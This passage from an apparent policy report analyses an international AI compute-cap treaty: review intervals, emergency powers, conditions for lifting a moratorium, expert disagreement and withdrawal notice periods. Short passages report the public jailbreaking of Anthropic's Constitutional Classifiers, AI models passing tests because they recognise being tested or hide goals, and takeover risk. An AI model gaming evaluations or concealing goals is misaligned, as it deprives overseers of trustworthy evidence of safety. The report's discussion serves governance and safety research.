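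The process is also slow by the standards of AI. Governments adopted the first adjustments on 29 June 1990, and these entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The latest, adopted on 9 November 2018, entered into force on 21 June 2019, according to Canada Treaty Series' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2019). A lag of seven or eight months matters little for the ozone layer, which recovers over decades. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the computation needed for a given model would fall by about half in that time. If a panel took a year to report, a proposal then waited six months for a meeting, and the decision took another eight months to apply, algorithmic efficiency would rise almost elevenfold over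 the 26-month cycle.

### Whether three years is too long

The right interval between reviews depends on how quickly the models that developers can train under the cap improve. The table shows how many times more computation a developer would have needed at the last review to match a model trained at the cap today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | 6 months after the review | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
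|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| 3 times | 1.7 | 3 | 27 | 243 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The threefold rate is a 2024 estimate. AI systems now do much more of the research than they did then, so the current rate may well be higher. An effective research ban would lower it. The tenfold row shows how badly a fixed interval could fail if the ban did not work.

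If governments were willing to let the cap weaken by a factor of three between reviews, a three-year interval would be short enough only if efficiency rose by a factor of no more than about 1.4 a year. At the historical rate, they would need to review the cap every year, and at the tenfold rate, about every six months. Three years is therefore too long unless the research ban is working very well, and the MIRI texts also anticipate that the interval may have to be shorter.

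That interval is more reasonable for questions that change slowly, such as whether inspections are intrusive enough or whether the technical body has the right staff. It would be too long if a discovery made the whole approach obsolete, such as a kind of AI that needed few specialised chips. Lowering the cap would not help much then, and governments would have to rewrite the treaty quickly. The MIRI treaty draft allows special sessions of all the parties. A good treaty would also say what triggers one, for example a request from a third of the parties or a finding that efficiency had risen more than fivefold in a year.

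Drafters could also write reductions into the treaty in advance, as the Montreal Protocol's negotiators did. The adjusted text cut the main CFCs to 25% of their 1986 level in 1994 and to zero in 1996, without a further decision. An AI treaty could lower the cap by 24% every three months, which would offset a threefold yearly gain almost exactly. Reviews would correct the schedule, and if a conference deadlocked, the cap would keep falling instead of freezing.

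The schedule would set the wrong cap if the drafters misjudged the rate. If the research ban held yearly gains to 1.2 times, three years of automatic cuts would leave the cap about 16 times stricter than intended. Even if the drafters guessed correctly, the cap would fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years. Under the MIRI agreement, developers can train below 10^22 without permission, so that threshold would have to fall as well, and inspectors would soon be approving runs that a small university laboratory could do.

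### Lowering the cap quickly and raising it slowly

Raising the cap by mistake could do much more harm than lowering it by mistake. If the parties lowered it wrongly for thirty days, developers would lose a month. But thirty days under a wrongly raised cap would be long enough for a company with 100,000 H100 chips to complete a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, 130 times the old cap, and lowering the cap again would not undo the run.

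Lowering the cap and raising it should therefore follow different procedures. For a reduction, the technical staff could act immediately and let governments confirm or reverse the decision later. For an increase, governments should see the evidence first, and the new cap should take effect only after a delay, in case someone finds a mistake. The Montreal Protocol's six months of notice before a meeting and six-month wait after it would suit an increase in an AI treaty's cap much better than a reduction. The Protocol uses one procedure for both, which is less risky for chemicals because a government that allows too much of one in one year can allow less in the next.

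Both MIRI texts allow for part of this by giving the director-general a thirty-day emergency power, which applies when inaction would pose a security risk. The power covers the cap, the size of chip cluster that inspectors must monitor, and the boundaries of banned research.

But the wording also allows the director-general to raise the cap. Suppose a state outside the treaty is close to a dangerous system, and an ally of the director-general argues that the members must build a defence against it first. Waiting would arguably pose a security risk, and raising the cap for thirty days would allow enough time for the run described above. The United States or China could veto the change under the MIRI agreement, but stopping it under the treaty draft would take a majority of the council. Drafters could prevent this by allowing the director-general only to tighten limits.

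The text also does not prevent the director-general from issuing the same emergency change again on day 31. This might be useful if one council member was blocking a reduction that the others thought urgent, but it would also let an unelected official keep a limit in place for years against the wishes of the governments that set up the office. The council could dismiss the director-general, but governments should not have to do that to settle a dispute about chip clusters. A better rule would forbid a second emergency change based on the same evidence.

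The main objection to quick reductions is that they could accumulate. Scher and colleagues worry about overzealous officials who impose restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit. Suppose staff misread a test in 2031 and cut the cap to a third of its level. If raising the cap takes 45 of the sixty votes, any 16 governments could make the mistake permanent. Knowing this, the others would resist giving the staff emergency powers at all. A simple answer is to have an emergency reduction expire at the next yearly meeting unless a majority confirms it, while still requiring 45 votes to raise the cap above its previous level.

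### Whether frequent reviews endanger the treaty

Frequent review meetings keep the moratorium's limits up to date, but each meeting where the parties can lift the moratorium adds a risk that they will lift it too early.

Suppose that development remains unsafe for fifteen years, and that at each review where the parties can lift the ban, there is a 2% chance that they do so anyway. The chance that they lift it too early is about 10% if they hold these reviews every three years, and about 26% if they hold them every year.

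Longer intervals between reviews would also keep the ban in place for longer after development became safe. If that happened at a random time between reviews, the parties would wait eighteen months on average for the next three-yearly conference, but only six months for a yearly one. On the earlier assumption that unrestricted AI adds one percentage point to growth, the extra year would leave the economy about 1% smaller. But yearly reviews add about 16 percentage points to the chance of lifting the ban too early. If lifting it too early carried a 10% risk of extinction, the estimate MIRI relies on, the extra reviews would add about 1.6 percentage points to the chance that everyone dies. A government that accepted these numbers would choose three-yearly reviews, while one that put the risk of extinction at 0.1% instead of 10% would choose yearly reviews.

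The 2% figure is invented, and the risk may not grow in proportion to the number of meetings. A rare conference attracts more lobbying than a routine one. If pressure to lift the ban builds at the same rate however often the parties meet, holding fewer meetings only makes each one riskier. The voting threshold may matter more than the interval between meetings, as it has for the whaling moratorium.

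A treaty could set different intervals for tightening and loosening its limits. The parties could hold a technical meeting every year that could lower the cap or leave it alone, but consider motions to raise the cap or end the treaty only at every third meeting. Over fifteen years they would have fifteen chances to tighten the limits and five to loosen them. States that expect to want looser limits, as Norland does, would call this one-sided, and some might refuse to join. Their objection would be stronger if the treaty let every third meeting postpone a decision on loosening the limits. The treaty should require a vote at that meeting on any proposal from the technical staff to loosen them, so that opponents of an increase must at least defend their position in public.

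## How to judge whether the moratorium is still needed

A review conference that can lift the ban needs a way to tell whether AI development has become safe. The treaty could leave that to each government's judgement, or it could include a relaxation condition, which raises the cap once it is met. Suggested conditions range from a fixed date to a mathematical proof, but few are both easy to check and closely related to safety.

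### Finke's four criteria

Finke grades the possible conditions on four properties, which he ranks in this order:

- Accuracy. The condition should hold only if the risks are under control, even when companies or governments try to manipulate the result.
- Preservation of sovereignty. Each state should keep a realistic way to act on its own view of the risks.
- Verifiability. The parties should be able to agree on whether the condition holds.
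- Precedent. States trust a condition more if it has worked in an earlier treaty.

The ranking rests on the assumptions that the governments that sign fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they expect unrestricted AI to bring large economic gains. Frightened governments tolerate more intrusion, as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did when they let international inspectors into their nuclear plants. Governments that expect large gains care more about the test's accuracy, because an inaccurate test might keep the ban in place after development has become safe.

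The ratings are Finke's own judgement, and other people might fill in the table differently.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
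| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A test that a later body writes | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Finke uses "preparedness" for everything that reduces the risk, from alignment research to plans for mass unemployment. Expert consensus and technical milestones both count as preparedness and share a row in his table, although they could fail in quite different ways. Withdrawal frees only the state that leaves, so it is more an exit clause than a test of safety. Finke is also inconsistent about the option of having no condition, rating its precedent as low in his text but medium in his table.

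How the four properties are ranked affects which condition looks best. If a high rating earns 3 points, a medium one 2 and a low one 1, the fixed date scores highest when all four properties count equally, with 9 points to 8 for progress in preparedness. If accuracy counts four times, sovereignty three times, verifiability twice and precedent once, progress in preparedness scores highest, with 23 points to 19 for the date. Finke doesn't add up scores, and the ratings are too rough for the totals to mean much. Still, his preference for a test of safety over a date depends on governments caring most about accuracy. Governments that mainly wanted a familiar condition that is easy to check would choose the date.

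### No condition, or only a date

Some people want no condition for lifting the moratorium because they think nobody should ever build the most powerful systems. Finke's example is Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues against building AI that is at once highly intelligent, general and autonomous, and in favour of tools that people can control. People who expect such systems to take power away from humans even when they work as designed have little use for a test of whether they do.

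A treaty that sets no condition for ending could still end if all its parties agreed. Finke rates this arrangement's accuracy as medium, assuming that every government would agree only if the risk had fallen. But sixty governments in a deep recession might agree because they wanted economic growth, and one government could refuse long after the danger had passed.

A date has the opposite weakness, since it arrives whether or not anyone has solved the problems that prompted the moratorium. Finke thinks a date works best as a stopgap that keeps the limits in place while the parties work out a better test.

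### The absence of incidents

Existing AI systems would stay in use under the moratorium, so governments could track the harm they cause and treat a long period with little harm as a reason to raise the cap. Finke cites the AI Risk Repository, a database that recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. At that rate, a condition of zero incidents would never be met. The treaty would have to define how serious an incident must be to count, and when to attribute it to the AI system rather than its user.

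The count is also easy to manipulate. Finke warns that someone who wants to keep the ban could cause incidents on purpose. A company that wants the ban lifted could hide its own incidents.

Even an honest count of incidents would reveal little about whether unrestricted development is safe, because the models in use would be much weaker than those the treaty is meant to prevent. Suppose governments think there is a 50% chance that unrestricted development would be safe. They expect a 95% chance of five years without a serious incident if it would be safe, and an 80% chance if it wouldn't, because weak models rarely do great damage. After five years without a serious incident, their estimate of the chance that unrestricted development would be safe should rise from 50% to only 54%. Finke calls the absence of incidents weak evidence, so his rating of medium accuracy seems too high.

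### Technical milestones

The treaty could instead specify results that researchers must achieve before the cap rises. Finke sketches several without recommending them, and he doesn't think any would be enough alone.

The most demanding condition is a proof of safety, an idea Finke takes from a 2023 paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. Researchers would extract the algorithm that a neural network has learned, write the safety requirements in formal logic, and have a computer check a proof that the algorithm meets them. Finke would require proofs for systems that could deliver a significant share of the economic benefits of unrestricted AI, so that a developer could not satisfy the condition with a proof about a trivial program.

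Such a proof would be easy to check, but listing everything that counts as harm would be hard, and a system could meet the requirements while still causing a harm they failed to rule out. Many developers also consider such proofs unattainable. If they are right, this condition would amount to a permanent ban.

A less ambitious milestone would require developers to explain a model's output completely in terms of "features", the distinct concepts that the model computes with. Researchers have no agreed way to measure whether an explanation is complete. If the treaty accepted an explanation that covered 99% of a model's computation, the explanation might still leave out the part that mattered.

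The treaty could also require a model to withstand attack. Finke describes a test of Constitutional Classifiers, filters that Anthropic built to stop its models from giving dangerous answers. Paid testers spent a combined 3,000 hours looking for a single strategy that would get harmful answers to all ten test questions, and none succeeded. Anthropic then opened the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have raised the cap even though the defence could be broken.

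If attackers succeed at a constant rate, the first result, 3,000 hours without a success, is compatible at the usual 95% confidence level with a rate as high as one success per 1,000 hours. At that rate, attackers who spent 100,000 hours a year on a widely used system might succeed 100 times. Even one success could be too many if the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Models can also behave well in tests because they recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that not observing failures doesn't show that a model is reliable across settings, and advises reading its results alongside the findings on the model's awareness of evaluations. This would matter even more in a treaty test, because a model with hidden goals would have a strong reason to pass.

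Whichever of these milestones is used, and however good the tests are, researchers can demonstrate their methods only on models small enough to be legal while the cap is in force. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in much more capable systems, when people could no longer recover from a failure. A method could therefore pass every test available under the treaty and fail on the first system trained after the treaty ends. Raising the cap gradually would help, but it would also bring the world closer to that danger.

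Alignment might also be too narrow a test for ending the moratorium. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that works on AI treaties, points out that one developer's aligned AI won't necessarily stop another developer from building an unaligned one. Everyone's safety would then depend on whether aligned systems could defend against hostile ones, and the group finds that researchers have done little work on this. A treaty would need to require tests of those defences as well as of the models.

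Finke also urges AI companies to turn the conditions they already set for releasing a model into conditions for relaxing a treaty. Those conditions would need much sharper wording first, or sixty governments could argue over them for years. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, for example, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's judgement that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. A few days earlier METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that AI was making Anthropic's research and development about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps up to 3 times. That estimate concerned a different model, used inside the company, but Mowshowitz considers the two models reasonably close. He accepts Anthropic's decision on a biology threshold but complains that the company hasn't made clear what score would have changed it.

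### A joint project, or a test that someone writes later

Another proposal would keep the cap in place until governments had set up a single international project to develop advanced AI, and would still bind everyone outside the project afterwards. This would address the race between companies, whose leaders often say they would like to go more slowly but can't because a rival would overtake them. A joint project would have no comparable rival.

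Finke rates this condition high on verifiability, and it would be easy to tell whether the project existed. But Scher and colleagues want a project that "proceeds with due caution", and caution is about as hard to verify as safety. The project would also need its own rule for when to train stronger systems, so it would face the original question again. Governments might never create it, since it could become more powerful than any of them. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the ban in force by staying out.

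Finke himself recommends leaving the test to an organisation that the treaty sets up. He borrows the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed mainly to research and agreed on binding limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. The parties to an AI treaty would agree on limits first, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins, and would postpone only the decision about when to loosen them.

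The organisation might write a bad test. Its staff would have a reason to set conditions that nobody could meet if its budget depended on the moratorium, while experts who expected to return to jobs at AI companies would have a reason to set conditions that were too easy to meet. Finke would guard against this by requiring the parties to accept the conditions, but that brings back the risk of deadlock. He also suggests surveying American and Chinese experts about which risks matter and how to address them. He expects contradictory answers at present, but governments could start the survey without waiting for a treaty.

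### MIRI's longer list

Scher and colleagues would combine several tests for lifting the limits. These might include a strong field of alignment research with years of success behind it, an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and the cautious global project. World leaders might add requirements on unemployment, the concentration of power and geopolitical stability. The list is tentative, and Scher and colleagues leave the details open to debate.

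Requiring all of these would protect against a mistake in any one of them, but it would also make the ban last much longer. If each of the first four conditions had an independent 80% chance of being met by 2048, there would be a 41% chance that all four were met. Adding the three extra requirements, with the same odds, would lower that to 21%. The drop would be smaller if the conditions tended to be met or missed together, as they probably would. But each addition would still give opponents of lifting the ban another reason to refuse, as the missing inspection system did with the whaling moratorium.

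Some of the extra requirements have little to do with whether superintelligence is safe. For example, a government might reasonably want a plan for mass unemployment before it allows AI that could cause it. But if the treaty required every party to solve that problem, one country's failed labour policy could keep the cap in place for every country. Finke's version is milder because it would only require each state to report on its preparations, though a government could submit a good report without preparing much.

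### Scientific consensus and public support

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". It sets no figure for either, which is normal in a short public statement, but a treaty would have to define both more precisely.

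Public support is a test of whether the people who would bear the risk consent to it, and they have a claim to be asked. It can't show that a system is safe, since most people have no way of knowing. Measuring support would also be difficult. According to Finke, polls suggest that the public in the United States and Britain might support limits, but there is little data for most countries. AI companies could pay for a large advertising campaign before a decisive poll, and a government that controls its press could produce whatever result it liked. A vote in each parliament would be easier to verify, though in some countries it would reflect only what the government wanted.

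Scientific consensus bears more directly on safety, and the treaty could set up a council of experts to determine whether there is a consensus. Finke considers asking the council to estimate the chance of human extinction over 25 years with and without the agreement. As printed, his rule would end the agreement if it substantially lowers the risk, which is backwards. He presumably means that the agreement should end once it no longer lowers the risk by much.

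Even the corrected rule has a flaw, because a treaty can stop lowering the risk for two different reasons. Development may have become safe, or secret projects may have made the cap useless. If the council put the risk at 10% without the treaty and 9.5% with it, governments following the rule would end a treaty they ought to repair. The rule should also require that the risk without the treaty be low before governments end it.

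Governments must decide how low the risk should be, and Finke expects them to disagree with the council and with one another. One state might fear unemployment more than rogue AI, and another might accept a risk that its neighbours find intolerable.

Experts are far from a consensus. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The other 62% put the chance lower. If a treaty could end once 60% of experts put the risk below 10%, that survey would have satisfied the condition two years before MIRI published its drafts.

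Leading AI researchers disagree more than those percentages suggest. In 2023 Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has called the idea that AI threatens humanity "complete B.S." The disagreement doesn't seem to be narrowing as AI improves. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia.

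### Whether experts could apply the test

Even if the parties agreed on a question for the council, its members might be unable to answer it reliably. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence from a much smaller task given to ten AI safety researchers. An AI model wrote 135 proposals for safety research in response to 45 prompts. Four researchers scored the proposals for each prompt from 1 to 5 and recorded their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

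Before the discussions, researchers who compared the same two proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion improved agreement only on judgements made with strong confidence. Researchers from the other pair agreed with those judgements 68% of the time, but agreement across all judgements was just 49%. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs of proposals, on which they estimate that researchers agree 77% of the time. Another researcher had scored both proposals in 50 of these pairs, and agreement on those was 83%.

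A treaty council couldn't filter its work in this way. It would have to answer a single question, probably when the evidence was closely balanced, even if its members felt unsure.

In the recorded discussions, 17% of the researchers' disagreements arose because one of them had misread the proposal, which more care would fix. But 23% came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave, and another 21% from different views of what makes research valuable. A council judging the safety of superintelligence would have the same disagreements, and its members couldn't run the experiment that would settle them without breaking the cap.

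*TASTE* may make experts look worse than they are. Commenters on the forum LessWrong worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, whereas a treaty council could take months. Experts can also have decent judgement despite low agreement. If every pair had a right answer and researchers made independent mistakes, 68% agreement would mean that each was right 80% of the time. But experts who trained in the same places and read the same papers often make the same mistakes, and all ten came from two organisations. Choosing a good research project is also a different skill from judging whether a finished system is safe.

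Governments may not be able to rely on AI systems to do the judging. Baig and colleagues tested leading models on the 92 pairs, and their accuracy ranged from 41% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Only the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, beat chance by more than the margin of error. It reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. Some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

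According to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, newer models score worse than older ones once a shortcut is removed, especially OpenAI's models, and scores end up below chance. He suggests the models may simply have a different philosophy of research from the people who wrote the answers. If so, governments that relied on AI judges would adopt that philosophy without choosing it.

AI does far better when a computer can score the result. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, and a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the best human expert with less than half the computation and at about a thirtieth of the cost. AI could therefore greatly help a treaty body with milestones that have a score, such as resistance to attack. It would be much less useful for deciding whether passing those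 milestones meant that superintelligence was safe. Developers could also use the same skill to reach the milestones sooner, whether or not their systems had become safer.

### Who has to prove what

When experts are this divided, the result may depend on which side has to prove its case. Suppose 30 members of the treaty's 50-expert council think in 2036 that development above the cap would be safe, and 20 think it would be dangerous. The treaty could end the ban only if enough members find development safe, or it could end the ban unless enough find it dangerous.

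| Share of the council needed | If safety must be shown | If danger must be shown |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | Ban ends | Ban ends |
| Two-thirds | Ban stays | Ban ends |
| Three-quarters | Ban stays | Ban ends |

With the same experts holding the same opinions, the burden of proof decides the outcome at the higher thresholds but makes no difference under a simple majority.

Which side must win a three-quarters majority also affects how much someone could gain by packing the council. Suppose 30 of its 50 members support development and 20 oppose it. If safety must be shown, supporters need 38 votes, eight more than they have. They could wait for eight sceptics to change their minds or get them replaced. If danger must be shown, opponents need eighteen more. The treaty should therefore set the rules for appointing experts before anyone knows how they will vote, and prevent governments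 from replacing their nominees just before a decision.

A yes-or-no vote doesn't show how worried the minority is. Suppose the thirty council members who voted "safe" put the risk of extinction at 1% and the other twenty put it at 20%. The average is 8.6%, close to the 10% that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable.

If governments count only economic output, extending the moratorium by a year is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. On the growth figures used earlier, the extra year would leave the economy about 1% smaller from then on, whereas extinction would eliminate it. At an average risk of 8.6%, a year of research would have to remove about an eighth of the risk. For the twenty pessimists it would have to remove a twentieth, and for the thirty optimists all of it. People value their lives for more than their output, so this calculation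 is biased towards lifting the moratorium.

The argument for making developers prove safety is that a mistaken delay can end next year, while a mistaken release may be permanent. The objection is that proof may never come. Under a three-quarters rule, thirteen of the fifty experts could keep the ban in place forever, and at least that many would probably disagree with the rest on almost any question about AI. Three or four members who, like Aguirre, would oppose such systems on principle would bring the council even closer to a permanent veto.

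The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues drew up for the Existential Risk Observatory, would allow development above a compute threshold but require developers to undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable. MIRI's plan instead begins with a halt, and the parties decide when to end it. Under the conditional treaty, countries would lose much less of AI's benefit if AI turned out to be safe, and governments could sign it without first agreeing that the danger was real.

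Its weak point is the word "unacceptable". As an example of a precise threshold, the Existential Risk Observatory cites American nuclear regulators' goal of keeping the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year. A 10% risk of extinction over 25 years is about 42 times that annual risk, and extinction is far worse than a damaged reactor. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from how often its pumps and valves fail, but nobody has data like that for superintelligence, so an institute couldn't prove that the risk was above 1 in 10,000, nor could a developer prove that it was below. Institutes could order a pause on the first day if they may call a risk unacceptable because nobody can measure it, but if they must demonstrate the danger, they may have to wait until a system has already caused serious harm.

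A treaty could also make the ban easier to lift over time, by requiring three-quarters of the council for the first ten years, two-thirds for the next ten, and a simple majority after that. The council that split 60 to 40 would keep the ban in 2036 but end it from 2048, so thirteen members could no longer block the decision indefinitely. However, the danger wouldn't shrink just because twenty years had passed, and companies would know when to expect an easier vote. The schedule makes sense only if the parties believe that experts who still disagree after twenty years of research are unlikely to settle the matter with more time. If the twenty sceptics could name a result that would change their minds, the parties would do better to keep the three-quarters rule and fund the research.

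## When a state may leave, and how much notice it must give

A government that wants to resume development but can't win a vote to lift the ban may decide to withdraw from the treaty on its own. Miotti's 2023 draft, the MIRI treaty draft and Finke's proposal would all allow this under an extraordinary-events clause, which lets a state withdraw once it decides that events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Diplomats wrote the clause for the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and reused it in later arms control treaties.

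### The extraordinary-events clause, phrase by phrase

The version in If Anyone Builds It follows the 1963 wording almost exactly. Suppose Norland wants to use it.

- "In exercising its national sovereignty": the right belongs to each state, so Norland needs nobody's permission.
- "If it decides": the condition is Norland's own decision. If the clause began "if extraordinary events have occurred", other governments could argue that none had.
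- "Extraordinary events": the treaty has no definition. The events need not be unforeseen, as they must be under the Vienna Convention's rule on changed circumstances, so Norland could cite an outsider's AI project even though the drafters had planned for one.
- "Related to the subject matter of this Treaty": Norland can't leave over a fishing dispute. But AI affects jobs, growth and defence, so this phrase excludes much less than it does in a treaty about missiles.
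- "Have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country": "supreme" suggests national survival more than lost profits. Norland doesn't have to wait for actual harm, because to jeopardise something is only to put it at risk, but the danger should already exist.

In practice, the leaving state decides for itself whether its withdrawal is justified. The lawyer Abram Chayes, quoted in Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005), wrote of the same clause in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty that these questions are "all referred exclusively to the unilateral decision of the withdrawing party". The other members could accuse Norland of bad faith, but they would need a court with power to rule on the dispute, and Miotti's draft leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means the parties choose.

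Helfer found that most treaties don't require a state to explain why it is leaving, but arms control treaties usually do. Miotti's draft also requires a state to describe the events that led it to withdraw, while the MIRI treaty draft requires only notice to the treaty's agency. Leaving out the explanation looks like a mistake, because it is useful even when nobody can overrule it. If a state says it is leaving because of a suspicious data centre in a country outside the treaty, the other members can investigate and perhaps remove its reason for leaving.

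Drafters could instead allow withdrawal only if the technical body agrees that the events were real. Few governments would sign such a treaty, and one that believed its survival was at stake would probably leave anyway. Helfer warns that exit rules can be so strict that states refuse to join, or break the treaty when complying becomes too burdensome.

### How much warning the texts require

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a state must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the UN Security Council. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires 90 days. The notice periods in the AI proposals range from four to twelve months.

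| Treaty or proposal | Notice | Explanation required |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Yes |
| New START | 3 months | Yes |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | Not settled |
| ABM Treaty | 6 months | Yes |
| Miotti's draft | 6 months | Yes |
| 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons | 12 months | Yes |
| MIRI treaty draft | 12 months | No |

Finke gives the NPT's period as six months in an appendix, but this is an error.

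The most common notice periods in treaties of all kinds are twelve and six months, according to *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012). The leaving state must meet all its obligations until the period ends, and it remains responsible for any breach it committed before then.

Those obligations may be hard to enforce. Once Norland has given notice, it has little left to lose by cheating, like a state in the last year of an expiring treaty. A longer notice period gives the other states more time to react, but it also means inspectors must monitor a government in that position for longer.

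### How Finke arrives at four months

Finke works backwards from one scenario, in which a state outside the treaty that had been well behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre to house them. A member that wants to stay ahead needs to be free of the cap by the time the data centre is ready.

Finke takes building times from the research group Epoch AI. The fastest planned data centre of about a gigawatt would take twelve months to build, and the fastest frontier data centre completed so far took about four. He uses the shorter time as the notice period, assuming that members can't reliably predict or prevent the outsider's expansion and that building times stay the same.

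The two building times probably describe sites of very different sizes. The four-month site seems to be xAI's Colossus in Memphis. xAI says it installed 100,000 H100 chips there in 122 days in 2024, inside an empty factory. A gigawatt could power about 700,000 H100s, including their servers and cooling.

The result also depends heavily on the cap. Finke assumes a cap roughly equal to a single American data centre's contribution to a current frontier training run, which is far above MIRI's 10^24 FLOP. An outsider could reach MIRI's cap in 23 days with 1,000 H100s, and could install them in an existing building within weeks. Finke's method, applied literally, would then give a notice period of weeks. But models trained with that much compute already exist and wouldn't justify leaving the treaty. It would make more sense to base the notice period on how long an outsider needs to build a site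 that could train a dangerous model, but nobody knows how large that site would have to be.

As a check, Finke compares four months with the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed in *Exit, No Exit*. It falls at the 28th percentile, so about 24 of the agreements have shorter periods. The 86 appear to be the agreements with exit clauses in a random sample of 142 from the United Nations Treaty Series. Helfer notes that a large majority of the sample are agreements between only two states, and that more than half of the security agreements in it have no exit clause. Four months is not an extreme notice period among the 86, but we can't conclude from this that it suits a treaty on AI.

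Koremenos and Nau also found that notice periods are longer where members have a strong incentive to break their promises (reported in Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020, *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*). A compute cap clearly creates such an incentive, which counts against so short a notice period.

### What four months and twelve months would allow

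Suppose Norland gives notice on 1 January 2031 because it wants to race. Its largest AI company has 100,000 registered H100s, and on the same day it starts building a gigawatt data centre, which will take twelve months. The company obeys the cap until the exit takes effect. (Under the MIRI texts Norland would also have to give up its large clusters, but assume a treaty without that duty.)

The table shows how many months after giving notice Norland could finish a large training run if it runs the chips at 16-bit precision and half their peak speed.

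| Training run | Four months' notice | Twelve months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 4.8 months | 12.1 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | 11.7 months | 13.1 months |
| 10^27 FLOP, if the treaty stops Norland from building during the notice period | 11.7 months | 19.7 months |

For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the longer notice delays Norland by more than seven months. For the larger run, it delays Norland by only about six weeks, because Norland spends the year building a site seven times as powerful as the one it had. Twelve months' notice is much more effective when combined with a freeze on construction.

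The other members could stop selling chips to Norland within days and send more inspectors within weeks. In four months they could also hold an emergency conference and perhaps agree on sanctions. But that would leave little time to negotiate treaty changes that might persuade Norland to stay, and even less for their parliaments to approve them. A year would be enough for a serious negotiation, and it would include the next regular conference if the parties meet annually.

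A year's notice also makes it more likely that the leaving government will be replaced before the withdrawal takes effect. If an American president gave notice at a random point in a four-year term, there would be a 25% chance of an inauguration during a twelve-month notice period and an 8% chance during a four-month one. The real chances are lower, because presidents who dislike an agreement tend to leave it early in their terms. President Trump ordered the second American exit from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office.

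A longer notice period does not reduce Norland's head start over a rival that leaves in response. If China gives notice two months after Norland, it stays bound for two months after Norland is free, whether the period is four months or twelve. The treaty could remove that head start by allowing any other party to leave on the same day as the first, which would give Norland less to gain from going first. But a single notice would then set a date on which everyone could leave, and governments might start preparing for a race that none of them wanted.

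### When the threat comes from outside

A long notice period is worst for a member that has good reason to leave. Suppose an outsider starts building a data centre, and Norland discovers it two months later and gives notice the same day. The table compares when Norland and the outsider could begin training.

| Outsider's building time | Four months' notice | Twelve months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months after the outsider | 10 months after |
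| 12 months | 6 months before | 2 months after |

Finke's four-month notice period would therefore let Norland keep up with the fastest builder only if Norland discovered the site on the first day. If detection took two months, the notice period could be no longer than two months, which is shorter than the NPT's. For a gigawatt site that takes a year to build, with the same detection delay, ten months would be short enough.

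A ten-month disadvantage could tempt Norland to break the treaty in secret, which would be worse for the others than an announced exit. The members could instead act together against the outsider, through trade or chip exports, or raise the cap for every member at once, which needs no notice period under the MIRI agreement. Norland's problem is most serious when it alone believes the outsider is dangerous, and the others then have good reason to want time to check.

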